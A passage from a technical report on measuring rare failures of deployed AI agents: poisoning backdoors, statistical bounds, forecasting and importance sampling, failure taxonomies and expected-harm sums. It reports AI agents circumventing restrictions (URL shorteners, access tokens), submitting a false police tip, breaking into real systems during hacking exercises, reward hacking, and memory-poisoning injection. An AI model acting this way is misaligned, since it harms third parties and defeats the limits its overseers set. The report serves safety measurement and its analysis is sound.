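That team controlled the training. An outsider would have to slip harmful documents into the text a model learns from, which researchers call poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more of it. Under that assumption, the largest training set would have required about 43 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

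The backdoor in their main experiments simply made the model produce gibberish when its input contained a certain phrase. It is therefore uncertain whether so few documents could plant a more complicated behaviour, or one that survives the further training given to commercial models.

### What a clean test establishes

Suppose an agent gets through n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this is

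(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

At the usual 95% confidence level, we rule out any p that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The chance is exactly 5% when pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. The upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about

3/n.

After 10,000 clean trials, the limit is 0.03%. But a trigger that appears in one input in a million will be absent from all 10,000 trials 99% of the time. If the agent then handles ten million inputs, it will meet the trigger about ten times.

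The limit also holds only if the inputs in use come from the same sources as the test inputs, and in the same proportions. An attacker who has found the trigger can change those proportions. If they put it into one input in 100, and it always works, the failure rate is 1%, about 33 times the limit, even though the limit was correct for the mix of inputs tested.

A tester has to vary the inputs and also repeat each one. Ten thousand answers to one question put an upper bound on the failure rate for that question only. One answer to each of 10,000 questions bounds the average failure rate, but that average can hide a few questions the model often gets wrong. Angell and colleagues asked five small models 313 harmful questions. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most likely next word. When it answered each question 10,000 times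 with its usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

A test that finds no failures can't show whether a safety measure worked. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives the example of a model that completes code for comparing two secret passwords and sometimes writes a comparison whose running time could leak information about the secret. Two thousand attempts typically produce no such failure, either before or after the model receives extra training in secure code. The upper limit on the failure rate is therefore 0.15% both times, which doesn't show whether the training helped. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand attempts to establish that it had.

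Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Forecasting from near misses

If counting failures takes too many trials, a tester can instead measure how close the model comes to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a question's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds to it with some unwanted behaviour. A question that the model answers badly once in 10,000 times will look safe in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability still indicates how close the model comes to failing on it.

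Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one question in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for the most dangerous questions, log(−log Q(n)) falls roughly linearly as log n rises. They fitted this line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extended it.

Suppose one question in 100 has more than a 10⁻⁶ chance of eliciting the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has more than a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent shrinks in size by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of questions grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, it will be 2.67 for one question in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The forecast is that the worst of 100,000 questions will elicit the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, even though a test of 1,000 questions with one answer each would probably have shown nothing.

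Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about dangerous substances, using Claude models of the time. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their tests of this kind, the forecast was too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was too low in 72%. To test forecasts of misaligned actions, they varied the instructions given to a model and asked it multiple-choice questions. The forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

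These are good results for such a long extrapolation, but the test questions and the later questions came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of question, or attackers who adapt to the model's replies. They also did not extrapolate to more than 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They show mathematically that low forecasts must be expected if the test lacks a rare kind of input that later use contains. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, and a line fitted to the scores of the ordinary prompts gives no information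 about these attacks. A test of 44 prompts would contain no attacks 87% of the time, while a later set of 891 would contain at least one 94% of the time.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures fall closer to the forecast line. In their experiment, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. However, they tested it only on new examples of the kinds of attack used in training. Because the training needs examples of the attacks, it doesn't help against kinds that nobody has thought of.

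Angell and colleagues also built on the forecasting method by using better estimates of the elicitation probabilities, and they report reliable predictions for unseen questions. Their test was fairly easy because they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so most of the "unseen" questions closely resembled some used for the forecast.

### Making the failure common and correcting for it

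Another approach is to make the failure more common on purpose, count it, and correct for the increase. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If inputs normally occur with probability p(x) and the tester draws them with probability q(x) instead, each failure counts as

p(x) / q(x)

of a failure. A dangerous input that the tester has made 1,000 times as common therefore adds a thousandth of a failure to the count.

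Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four ways to estimate the probability that a random input makes a model produce a particular next token. They used three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs per case, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Two methods searched for inputs that would produce the token, then corrected for finding them more often than random sampling would. The other two did no search and extrapolated from the numbers inside the network or from its output scores. The search methods gave the best estimates.

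However, a search can fail to find the trigger. Wu and Hilton give the example of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that finding an input for a given output is infeasible, even though the output's probability is easy to calculate. A search could fail to find a well-hidden backdoor for much the same reason.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that searching often produced an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates, including the zeros, with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Without this adjustment, one of the extrapolation methods did better than searching. It tended to overestimate, while Parulekar and Liu's new method was usually closer to the truth but less cautious. The better choice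 depends on whether missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. All these results concern single tokens from models thousands of times smaller than those behind today's agents.

Reichherzer and colleagues apply the idea to a full-sized model. They compare the model before and after safety training, then reverse and exaggerate the difference until the failure is common enough to count. They estimate how often the failure occurs in the original model from about 1,000 answers checked for failures. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, and the method worked for rates as low as about one in 100,000. It requires access to both versions of the model and a failure that someone has already defined. Because it only measures how often that failure occurs on given prompts, it will not discover an unknown trigger.

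### Forecasts checked against real use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed the last reply and had the new model write it instead. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in these replies and used the rates as predictions, which OpenAI compared with what happened after release.

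The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When a rate changed by at least half, they got the direction right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", a kind of reward hacking first seen in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and real use, possibly in the software that generated the replies as well as in how the tools behaved. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

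Unlike invented test questions, this method samples natural triggers in roughly the proportions that users produce them. It also gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. But the main study covered ordinary ChatGPT conversations and excluded OpenAI's coding agent, and past conversations contain only the attacks people used against the previous model.

### Limited access and better defences

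Attackers in laboratory tests often have access to a model's weights and unlimited attempts. Real attackers usually have neither, and developers keep improving their defences. Using laboratory success rates without adjustment to estimate real risk would therefore be a mistake.

However, limiting an attacker's access protects less than it may seem to. In the calculation by Fawzi and colleagues, an attacker who controls only 1% of 10,000 dimensions needs a change ten times as large as the worst-case change, which is still a tenth as large as random noise would need to be. Wallace and colleagues needed full access to one model to find their triggers, but the triggers also worked on other models. Prompt injection requires no access to the model, because the attacker only has to leave text where the agent will read it. When many copies of an agent run on one model, a trigger that works on one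 copy will probably work on the rest.

Restricting the number of attempts is more effective. In the graphical interface without safeguards, an attacker with one attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded less than a quarter as often as one with 200. To poison a model, an attacker needs access to the training text and must later get the trigger in front of the model, and a developer can try to block either step.

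Defences have improved too, as the 0% result in the coding environment shows. But an attacker can look for the setting where defences are weakest. Suppose an agent works in ten settings, and attacks never succeed in nine of them but succeed 17.8% of the time in the tenth. The average success rate is 1.8%, but an attacker who knows to target the tenth setting will succeed ten times as often.

The added risk depends on how often attacks occur. If an attacker reaches one run in 100,000 and makes one attempt with a 17.8% chance of success, attacks will cause about two failures per million runs. If the agent also makes a harmful random error in one run in 10,000, hostile inputs would cause only about one in 57 of its failures. An agent that reads nothing from outside the company may be safer still.

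These figures can mislead in two ways. First, the attacker chooses the harm, so a successful attack may empty an account, whereas a random error would result in a misread total. Second, the frequency of attacks, unlike that of random errors, depends on their results, because attackers are likely to reuse a profitable attack.

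## What failure taxonomies of deployed agents show

Williams and colleagues could forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour only because they started with a list of them. Researchers call such a list a failure taxonomy, and they usually build it by reading traces, the full records of what agents read, wrote and did during their runs. Taxonomies of agent failures have multiplied since 2025. Researchers can sort random errors into categories too, so even a long taxonomy doesn't prove that agents' errors have structure.

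### From traces to categories

Building a failure taxonomy starts with choosing which systems, tasks and runs to read, and whether to include successful runs. Annotators then do open coding, in which they read traces without a fixed list of failure types and write a short label beside everything that goes wrong, such as "asked for the same file twice". They merge labels that mean the same thing and keep reading until new traces stop producing new labels. Then they write definitions, and several people apply these separately to the same traces to see whether they agree.

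Raw agreement is misleading when a failure is rare. If two annotators each mark a random 5% of traces, they will agree on 90.5% of them, mostly because both left the trace unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

κ is 0 when annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In the example, 95% agreement gives a κ of only 0.47, and 99% gives 0.89.

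A high κ shows that people can apply the definitions, but not that the categories have different causes. Even if a typist's errors all came at random moments, two people could agree perfectly on which were missing, doubled or swapped letters, and each category's share of the errors might stay the same from year to year.

If both the errors and their kinds are random, then for every category and every context

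P(category | context) = P(category).

A real failure mode should violate this equation under conditions someone can state. Its frequency should also differ between systems with relevant design differences, and a fix aimed at its supposed cause should make it rarer.

### MAST

Several taxonomies from 2026 start from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues presented in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). MAST is designed for systems in which several agents share a task, such as when one agent writes a program and another reviews it. Six expert annotators worked on the taxonomy, and the team then used a language model to label a larger collection of 1,642 traces from seven systems.

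The experts agreed with one another at a κ of 0.88. The language model agreed with them at 0.77, and at 0.79 on systems and tasks not used to develop the categories. The model's labels matched the experts' 94% of the time, but most failures are absent from most traces, so many labels would match by chance. A κ of 0.77 with 94% agreement implies that chance alone would produce about 74% agreement.

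MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories. The percentages below are shares of all the failure labels.

| Category | Share | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
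| Checking the result | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

These shares are percentages of all labels, not of runs, and one run can receive several labels. If runs averaged three labels each, agents would repeat steps in 47% of runs. If half the runs had a label, and only one each, the figure would be about 8%.

Failures differ by system. AppWorld often stopped too early, while HyperAgent mostly repeated steps and checked its results incorrectly, but the two systems worked on different tasks, which could explain the difference. A better comparison is between ChatDev and MetaGPT, which both imitate a software company with agents in different jobs. On the same programming tasks and with the same underlying model, MetaGPT had fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two categories but more in checking. A system that was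 simply more careful would have had fewer failures of every kind.

The evidence from repairs is weaker. Cemri and colleagues rewrote the role descriptions in ChatDev, which raised its success rate on 32 programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%, a gain of three tasks. Changing how the system checked its work before finishing raised the rate from 25.0% to 40.6%, a gain of five tasks. If two equally good systems each attempted 32 tasks independently, a given one would finish at least five tasks ahead about one time in nine. Even a reliable gain would not by itself show that the targeted failure had become rarer, since clearer instructions can help with many things.

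*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applies MAST to failed runs of agents that can consult a stronger model, and gives better evidence that particular modes depend on design. On SWE-bench, failures to check the result were common regardless of how the consultation worked. When the agent didn't choose when to consult, many failures consisted of ignoring the advice. Agents ignored advice much less often on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. Some of MAST's modes can occur only when agents communicate, so a comparison between systems has to account for how much their agents talk to one another.

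### Microsoft's red team

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. The team started with a list of failures it had found by attacking Microsoft's agents, rather than with a sample of traces. Other groups across the company vetted and refined the list, and the team then interviewed people who build agents elsewhere.

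The taxonomy separates security failures from safety failures. A security failure compromises the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, as when an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do. A safety failure affects the responsible use of the system and often harms users or society. Microsoft gives the example of a system that serves some users worse than others without being told to. The taxonomy also separates failures unique to agents, such as those in messages between agents, from failures that also occur in older AI systems, such as bias.

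Microsoft's main case is memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants a malicious instruction in an agent's long-term memory, and the agent later recalls and follows it, sending out private data. The condition for this failure is more specific than MAST's "repeating steps", and so are the proposed remedies. Developers can require outside approval before the agent stores a memory, restrict which components can read the memory, and control the format of stored memories.

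But the taxonomy doesn't estimate how often any of its failures occurs in use. A red team tries to make systems fail, so its successes show that a failure is possible but are weak evidence of how common it is. The list is most useful for the context search that ATHEANA requires.

### Why agents ate the marshmallow

Experimenters can test categories more directly by setting the conditions themselves. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow experiment, in which a child can have one marshmallow now or two later. At each of 20 steps, an agent had to write either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating, which the researchers counted as a failure, earned one point and ended the run, while waiting until the end earned two.

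The researchers varied whether the agent saw what other agents were doing, what age it had to play, how much it was supposed to like marshmallows, and whether it had to question itself before choosing. They tested all 64 combinations on eight models, for a total of 84,540 runs. Agents ate the marshmallow in 14,025 runs, or 16.6%, though the paper prints 17.6%. About 6% ate it at the start. After that, the chance that those that hadn't yet eaten it would do so averaged well under 1% per step.

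Two of the researchers built the taxonomy by reading 100 of the explanations that agents wrote just before eating and sorting them into seven categories. A language model then labelled all 14,025 explanations, and its labels agreed with the researchers' at a κ of 0.83 on a sample of 200. Impulse accounted for 37.4% of the explanations, weighing costs against benefits for 34.4%, self-control for 12.8% and fatigue for 10.6%.

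The mix of explanations depended strongly on the persona and the model. Agents playing a child cited impulse in 53.8% of their explanations, while those playing an elderly person did so in 18.7% and mostly weighed costs and benefits. Claude 3 Haiku weighed costs and benefits in 71.9% of its explanations, while GPT-OSS-20B cited impulse in 58.5% of its own.

The categories recur under stated conditions and differ by system, but they may have little to do with why the agents ate. Agents cited others' choices in 5.0% of explanations when they could see those choices and never when they couldn't. Yet seeing them made almost no difference to how often agents ate. Hiding the choices would therefore eliminate the "social contagion" category without much changing the number of failures. Fatigue is an equally doubtful cause, since language models don't get tired.

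Bogdanov and colleagues treat the explanations as texts, not as evidence of what happened inside the model. The agents may not have failed at all, since an agent told to play a child who craves marshmallows is arguably following its instructions when it eats one.

### Workarounds on real websites

Records from actual work are scarcer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes things Claude did on real websites and servers during tests and the company's own work. It sorts them into four categories:

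- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee;
- using services that shorten web addresses to evade the limits of its tool for fetching pages.

In most of the cases, Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic calls this persistence. It is a better candidate for a failure mode than the four categories because it describes a condition under which quite different actions occur. The same condition preceded much of the cheating that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

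To confirm it, we would also need to know how often Claude met a restriction and stopped. Those runs produce no incident to investigate, just as nobody counted the reactor crews who recognised that a panel was misleading.

The best-known case happened on 18 July 2026, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that one page concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for tips to the police. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area at the time, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

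The police system flagged the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic did not find the tip in its own test logs until 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

Persistence does not explain this error of commission, because nothing had blocked the agent. The relevant conditions seem to be a gap in the instructions and the presence of a form for submitting an answer. Anthropic thinks that stating the permitted actions and targets clearly might have prevented some of the failures. It could test this by running the same task many times on a copy of the page, with and without a line that forbids submitting forms. It responded immediately by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring works.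 This is a sensible precaution, but it can't show what caused any of the four kinds of failure, because it removes the opportunity for all of them.

Anthropic did test a suspected cause in another set of cases, four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). All four exercises came from the same partner. Each time, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

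Four incidents with the same unusual background are good evidence of a failure mode. The obvious explanation is that Claude thought its targets weren't real. Anthropic tested this by editing one transcript to strengthen the evidence that the targets were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely and attacked anyway. Correcting the false belief would therefore not be enough to fix the failure, at least in that case.

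### Symptoms, causes and changing lists

Most taxonomies record what went wrong but not why. An agent may repeat a step because it has lost track of an instruction, misread a tool's reply, or copied a failed call from its own record. MAST gives all three the same label, though each needs a different fix. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026), a review of text-analysis methods, classes MAST as describing recurring patterns without interpreting them beyond the observed data. Nuclear analysts had the same difficulty with the entry "operator fails to open valve", which does not give the cause of the failure.

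Choosing the main problem in a run is also harder than recognising that a problem is present. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software experience sorted failed runs into four categories derived from MAST, and their agreement on the main category was only 0.62 on a multi-rater kappa. They agreed better on where a repair should start, with all three picking the same step in 74% of cases. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), two experts labelled 330 cases. Their κ was 0.88 for a wrong consensus that suppressed a correct minority, but 0.65 for reasoning distorted by deference to authority. Labelling deference requires judging what influenced the reasoning, which is rarely clear from a transcript.

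Taxonomies also depend on which systems their builders studied. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) lists 65 types of failure, drawn from earlier research and from problems reported on GitHub. About 63% of the GitHub episodes belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. Inspecting 50 episodes individually gave a share of 78%, but the two methods gave the same result for only 36 of the 50.

Some of MAST's failure modes may disappear as designs change. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), three of them, including step repetition, require agents that share a single process and don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. Step repetition is the most common label in MAST, so applying its share to a system with separate contexts would overestimate how often it occurs there. The shares have also shifted within MAST. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026)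 cites figures from about 200 traces in which misalignment between agents made up 36.9% of failures, compared with 32.3% in the larger collection.

Most of these lists also begin with failures that somebody noticed. GitHub issues record problems that developers thought worth reporting, which favours crashes over plausible wrong answers. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses only runs that ended in a wrong answer, and acknowledges that it therefore misses problems in correct runs. Studying only failed runs can make a harmless behaviour look like a cause. For example, if agents ignored another agent's message in 60% of failed runs, that would seem important unless they also did so in 60% of successful runs.

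### Which rates a risk estimate can use

Calculating a failure rate requires counting both the failures and the runs in which they could have occurred. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents from agents in commercial use, such as runaway loops and exhausted budgets. Without the number of runs, it is impossible to tell whether these incidents reflect a serious problem or a negligible one. Microsoft's taxonomy and Anthropic's four categories have the same limitation, though both are useful lists of what to measure.

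MAST's published dataset, *MAD*, provides usable failure rates, though its table of shares does not. The dataset has a yes-or-no label for each of the 14 modes on every trace, along with the system, model and task, so anyone can calculate how often ChatDev repeated steps on a given set of tasks. These rates would apply to older models such as GPT-4o and to benchmark tasks, where failure usually means an unfinished program, and they don't measure severity. Bogdanov and colleagues have excellent denominators, with about 165 runs for each model in each condition, but they measure how often agents eat a marshmallow, which is relevant to few companies.

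The measured rate at which agents do something forbidden on the internet during a hacking exercise varies greatly with the choice of denominator. The first figure below comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which examines tests of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK's AI Security Institute. The other two come from Anthropic's searches for the four break-ins.

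| What was counted | Cases | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations | 9 | 43 runs of an exercise with internet access | 1 in 5 |
| Break-ins found in the first search | 3 | 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests that might have had internet access | 1 in 47,000 |
| Break-ins found in the widest search | 4 | 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |

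The cases differ in severity and involve different models, so the rows do not measure exactly the same thing, but most of the gap comes from the denominators. In a great many of the 481 million transcripts, Claude had no internet access and no reason to attack anything. The one-in-five figure fits the second factor of ATHEANA's sum, the chance of an unsafe action in a given context. With only 43 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%. Multiplying it by the number of all Claude's runs would make no sense, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic considers such break-ins unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to attack a system.

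The counts in the lower rows may also be too low. An automated first stage reduced the 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, and either stage could have missed cases. Anthropic's first search had missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

Continuous monitoring comes closest to measuring an average rate over the contexts that actually arise. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's automated monitoring found the model circumventing a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses by the model). If a run consists of 100 completions, that limit still allows a circumvention in as many as one run in 100. The rate could also be much higher among completions where the model meets a restriction it could circumvent. If those make up only one completion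 in 1,000, the same limit allows a rate of up to 10% among them.

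## Building a risk estimate from failure modes

Anthropic's limit of 0.01% of completions is an average over the contexts that happened to arise. To estimate harm from such a rate, an analyst has to break it down by context, judge how severe each kind of failure would be, and work out how many copies of the agent could fail together.

### The sum over contexts and modes

ATHEANA's sum gives the probability of a single event. Extending it to many failure modes and many agents gives the expected harm over a period:

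expected harm = n × Σ P(c) × P(m | c) × s × (1 − r).

Here n is the total number of actions the copies take in the period, P(c) is the share of those actions that fall in context c, and P(m | c) is the chance of failure mode m in that context. The severity s is the harm if nobody reverses the failure, and r is the chance that somebody does. Both s and r can vary by context and mode, and the sum runs over every combination of the two. Nagaraj and Lee build r from the chance of detecting a failure in time and the chance of remedying it once detected. If staff notice 80% of wrong payments in time and recover 90% of those, r is 72%.

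Suppose a company's agents pay a million invoices a year. The analyst lists contexts and failure modes from incident logs, published taxonomies, red-team attacks and conversations with the people who used to do the job. The contexts must not overlap, or the sum will count some failures twice. Past invoices show how often most contexts arise, and repeated tests show how often the agent fails in each. The frequency of attacks is harder to estimate, because past records are a poor guide to what attackers will do next. The numbers in the table are invented.

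| Context | Share of invoices | Failure mode | Chance in that context | Severity | Chance of recovery | Failures a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoice | 98.899% | Misreads the total | 0.1% | $200 | 90% | 989 | $20,000 |
| Day written before month | 1% | Pays on the wrong date | 50% | $20 | 50% | 5,000 | $50,000 |
| Payment tool times out | 0.1% | Pays twice | 30% | $2,000 | 80% | 300 | $120,000 |
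| Hidden instructions from an attacker | 0.001% | Pays the attacker | 20% | $50,000 | 10% | 2 | $90,000 |

The total loss is about $280,000 a year. Wrong dates make up four-fifths of the failures but less than a fifth of the loss, while the two payments to attackers account for nearly a third of it. Someone who ranked the errors only by frequency would work on the dates first.

Shared causes do not change this total as long as losses add up and r stays the same, but r may well change. Suppose the year's 1,000 timeouts all happen on one afternoon when the payment tool breaks down. The agents pay 300 invoices twice, and the staff can recover only 50 of the duplicates before the money is gone, instead of the 240 they would have recovered had the timeouts been spread over the year. The loss rises from $120,000 to $500,000. The analyst therefore has to list the causes that could affect many copies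 at once and cost each of them as a single event. A beta factor can account for shared causes that nobody can identify.

The list will also be incomplete, so the estimate needs a reserve for failure modes missing from it. The Good–Turing rule from statistics gives a rough size for this reserve by estimating the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. The rule divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of failures seen. If 200 recorded failures include ten kinds that occurred once each, the estimated chance is 5%.

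The cost of unlisted failures is much harder to guess. If 10,000 varied test invoices produced no failure outside the list, unlisted modes could still affect up to 0.03% of invoices under the 3/n bound, or 300 a year. These would add $120,000 if each cost $400 after recoveries, like the double payments, or $13.5 million if each cost $45,000, like the payments to attackers. The reserve can therefore be far larger than the cost of all the listed modes, and setting it to zero would leave most of the uncertainty out of the estimate.

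### When errors and stakes go together

A common shortcut is to multiply an average error rate by an average severity. To see when this works, let p be the chance of failure in a context and s the harm a failure does there after any recovery. Let E stand for the average over contexts, weighted by how often each arises. The covariance measures whether p and s tend to be high together:

Cov(p, s) = E[(p − E[p])(s − E[s])].

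Multiplying out the brackets leaves E[ps] − E[p]E[s], so

E[ps] = E[p]E[s] + Cov(p, s).

The left-hand side is the true expected harm per action. The shortcut keeps only E[p]E[s], so it is right only when the covariance is zero. For the invoices, the average error rate is 0.63%, and a failure on a randomly chosen invoice would cost $20.73 on average. Over a year's invoices, the product of these averages comes to $130,000, less than half the true figure. The covariance accounts for the other $149,000 or so.

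The shortcut can also err in the other direction. In another invented example, a failure costs $1 on 99% of tasks and $1,000 on the remaining 1%, and the agent fails on 1% of all tasks.

| Pattern of errors | Failure rate, low stakes | Failure rate, high stakes | True expected harm per task | Product of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate everywhere | 1% | 1% | $0.11 | $0.11 |
| More errors at high stakes | 0.91% | 10% | $1.01 | $0.11 |
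| More care at high stakes | 1.01% | 0.01% | $0.011 | $0.11 |

The average rate understates the harm ninefold in the second row and overstates it tenfold in the third.

Error rates could fall or rise as the stakes increase. A company can require approval for large payments, and training may make an agent more careful when a mistake would be serious, as in van Damme and Weibull's model of effort. But high-stakes tasks are often unusual, and attackers target tasks that involve more money. No published study appears to have measured how the error rates of deployed agents vary with the stakes.

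Nagaraj and Lee simulate what bankers call wrong-way risk, where losses become both more likely and larger at the same time. In 3% of sessions, an attack raises the chance of a harmful financial action from 0.4% to 18% per step. It also cuts the recoverable share of the damage from 85% to 25% and multiplies the agent's reach by 2.5. The true expected loss is $1,775 per session, while multiplying the separate averages gives $838. Attacks account for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. These inputs are illustrative too, so the simulation shows only how large the error from multiplying averages could be.

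### The fleet of 1,000 agents

We can now run the whole calculation for the two fleets from the beginning of the report. Both average ten harmful actions a day, but the second makes all its errors on one day in 1,000, when 10% of its 100,000 actions are harmful. Staff can reverse up to 50 harmful actions a day.

A real fleet might combine the two patterns, so the table includes a third fleet that does. It averages five random errors a day and, on one day in 2,000, has another 10,000 from a shared fault. All three fleets are hypothetical.

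| | Random errors | Rare bad day | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions a day, on average | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Left after staff reverse up to 50 a day, on average | Practically none | 9.95 | 4.98 |
| Chance of more than 1,000 in a day | About 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Usual result of a 30-day test | About 300 | None | About 150 |
| Chance that the test misses the bad day | No bad day to miss | 97.0% | 98.5% |

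The equal averages in the first row mean equal harm only if none of the harm is reversible. The fleet with the rare bad day has a one in 1,000 chance of taking more than 1,000 harmful actions on any given day, and a 31% chance of having at least one such day in a year.

The 30-day test is most misleading if you count actions instead of days. The true average failure rate is 100 times higher than the one-in-a-million upper limit that the 3/n bound gives for three million clean actions. All the actions on one day share that day's conditions, so the test contains only 30 independent observations of whether a day is bad. Thirty clean days are compatible with a bad day about every ten or eleven days. Ruling out a rate above one bad day in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean days, or more than eight years.

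A tester who suspects the right condition can create it and find the fault far sooner. Since 10% of actions fail under that condition, 30 independent test actions have a 96% chance of producing at least one failure. The analyst can separately estimate how often the condition arises, perhaps from a calendar or the tool supplier's record of outages.

### Checking the daily counts

A company that already has daily failure counts can check cheaply whether they look random. Divide the variance of the counts by their mean. For rare independent errors at a constant rate, the result should be close to 1. If the expected number of failures, Λ, itself changes from day to day, then

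variance / mean ≈ 1 + Var(Λ) / E[Λ].

Suppose half of all days have a rate of 5 failures and the other half have a rate of 15. The mean rate is 10 and its variance, Var(Λ), is 25, so the variance-to-mean ratio of the daily failure counts is (10 + 25)/10 = 3.5. If errors were random, the ratio measured over 30 days would fall between about 0.55 and 1.58 in 95% of tests, so a value of 3.5 would be strong evidence against the random-error model.

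The check is sensitive because a fleet takes so many actions. With n actions a day and a correlation ρ between any two of them, the ratio is about 1 + (n − 1)ρ. At 100,000 actions a day, a correlation of one in 100,000 doubles the variance. The fleet with the rare bad day has a correlation of about 0.1 and a true ratio of about 10,000.

Yet the check would usually miss that fleet, because every count is zero in 97% of 30-day tests, which leaves the ratio undefined. The mixed fleet is easier to misjudge, because 98.5% of its tests contain only the random errors and give a ratio near 1. Such a ratio applies only to the conditions that arose during the test.

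A steady failure mode also goes undetected in daily totals. If 0.1% of a fleet's 100,000 daily actions fall in a context where the agent fails 10% of the time, the fleet will average ten failures a day, with a variance-to-mean ratio close to 1. These failures all come from one context, but the daily totals look random. Counting failures separately by context would reveal the pattern.

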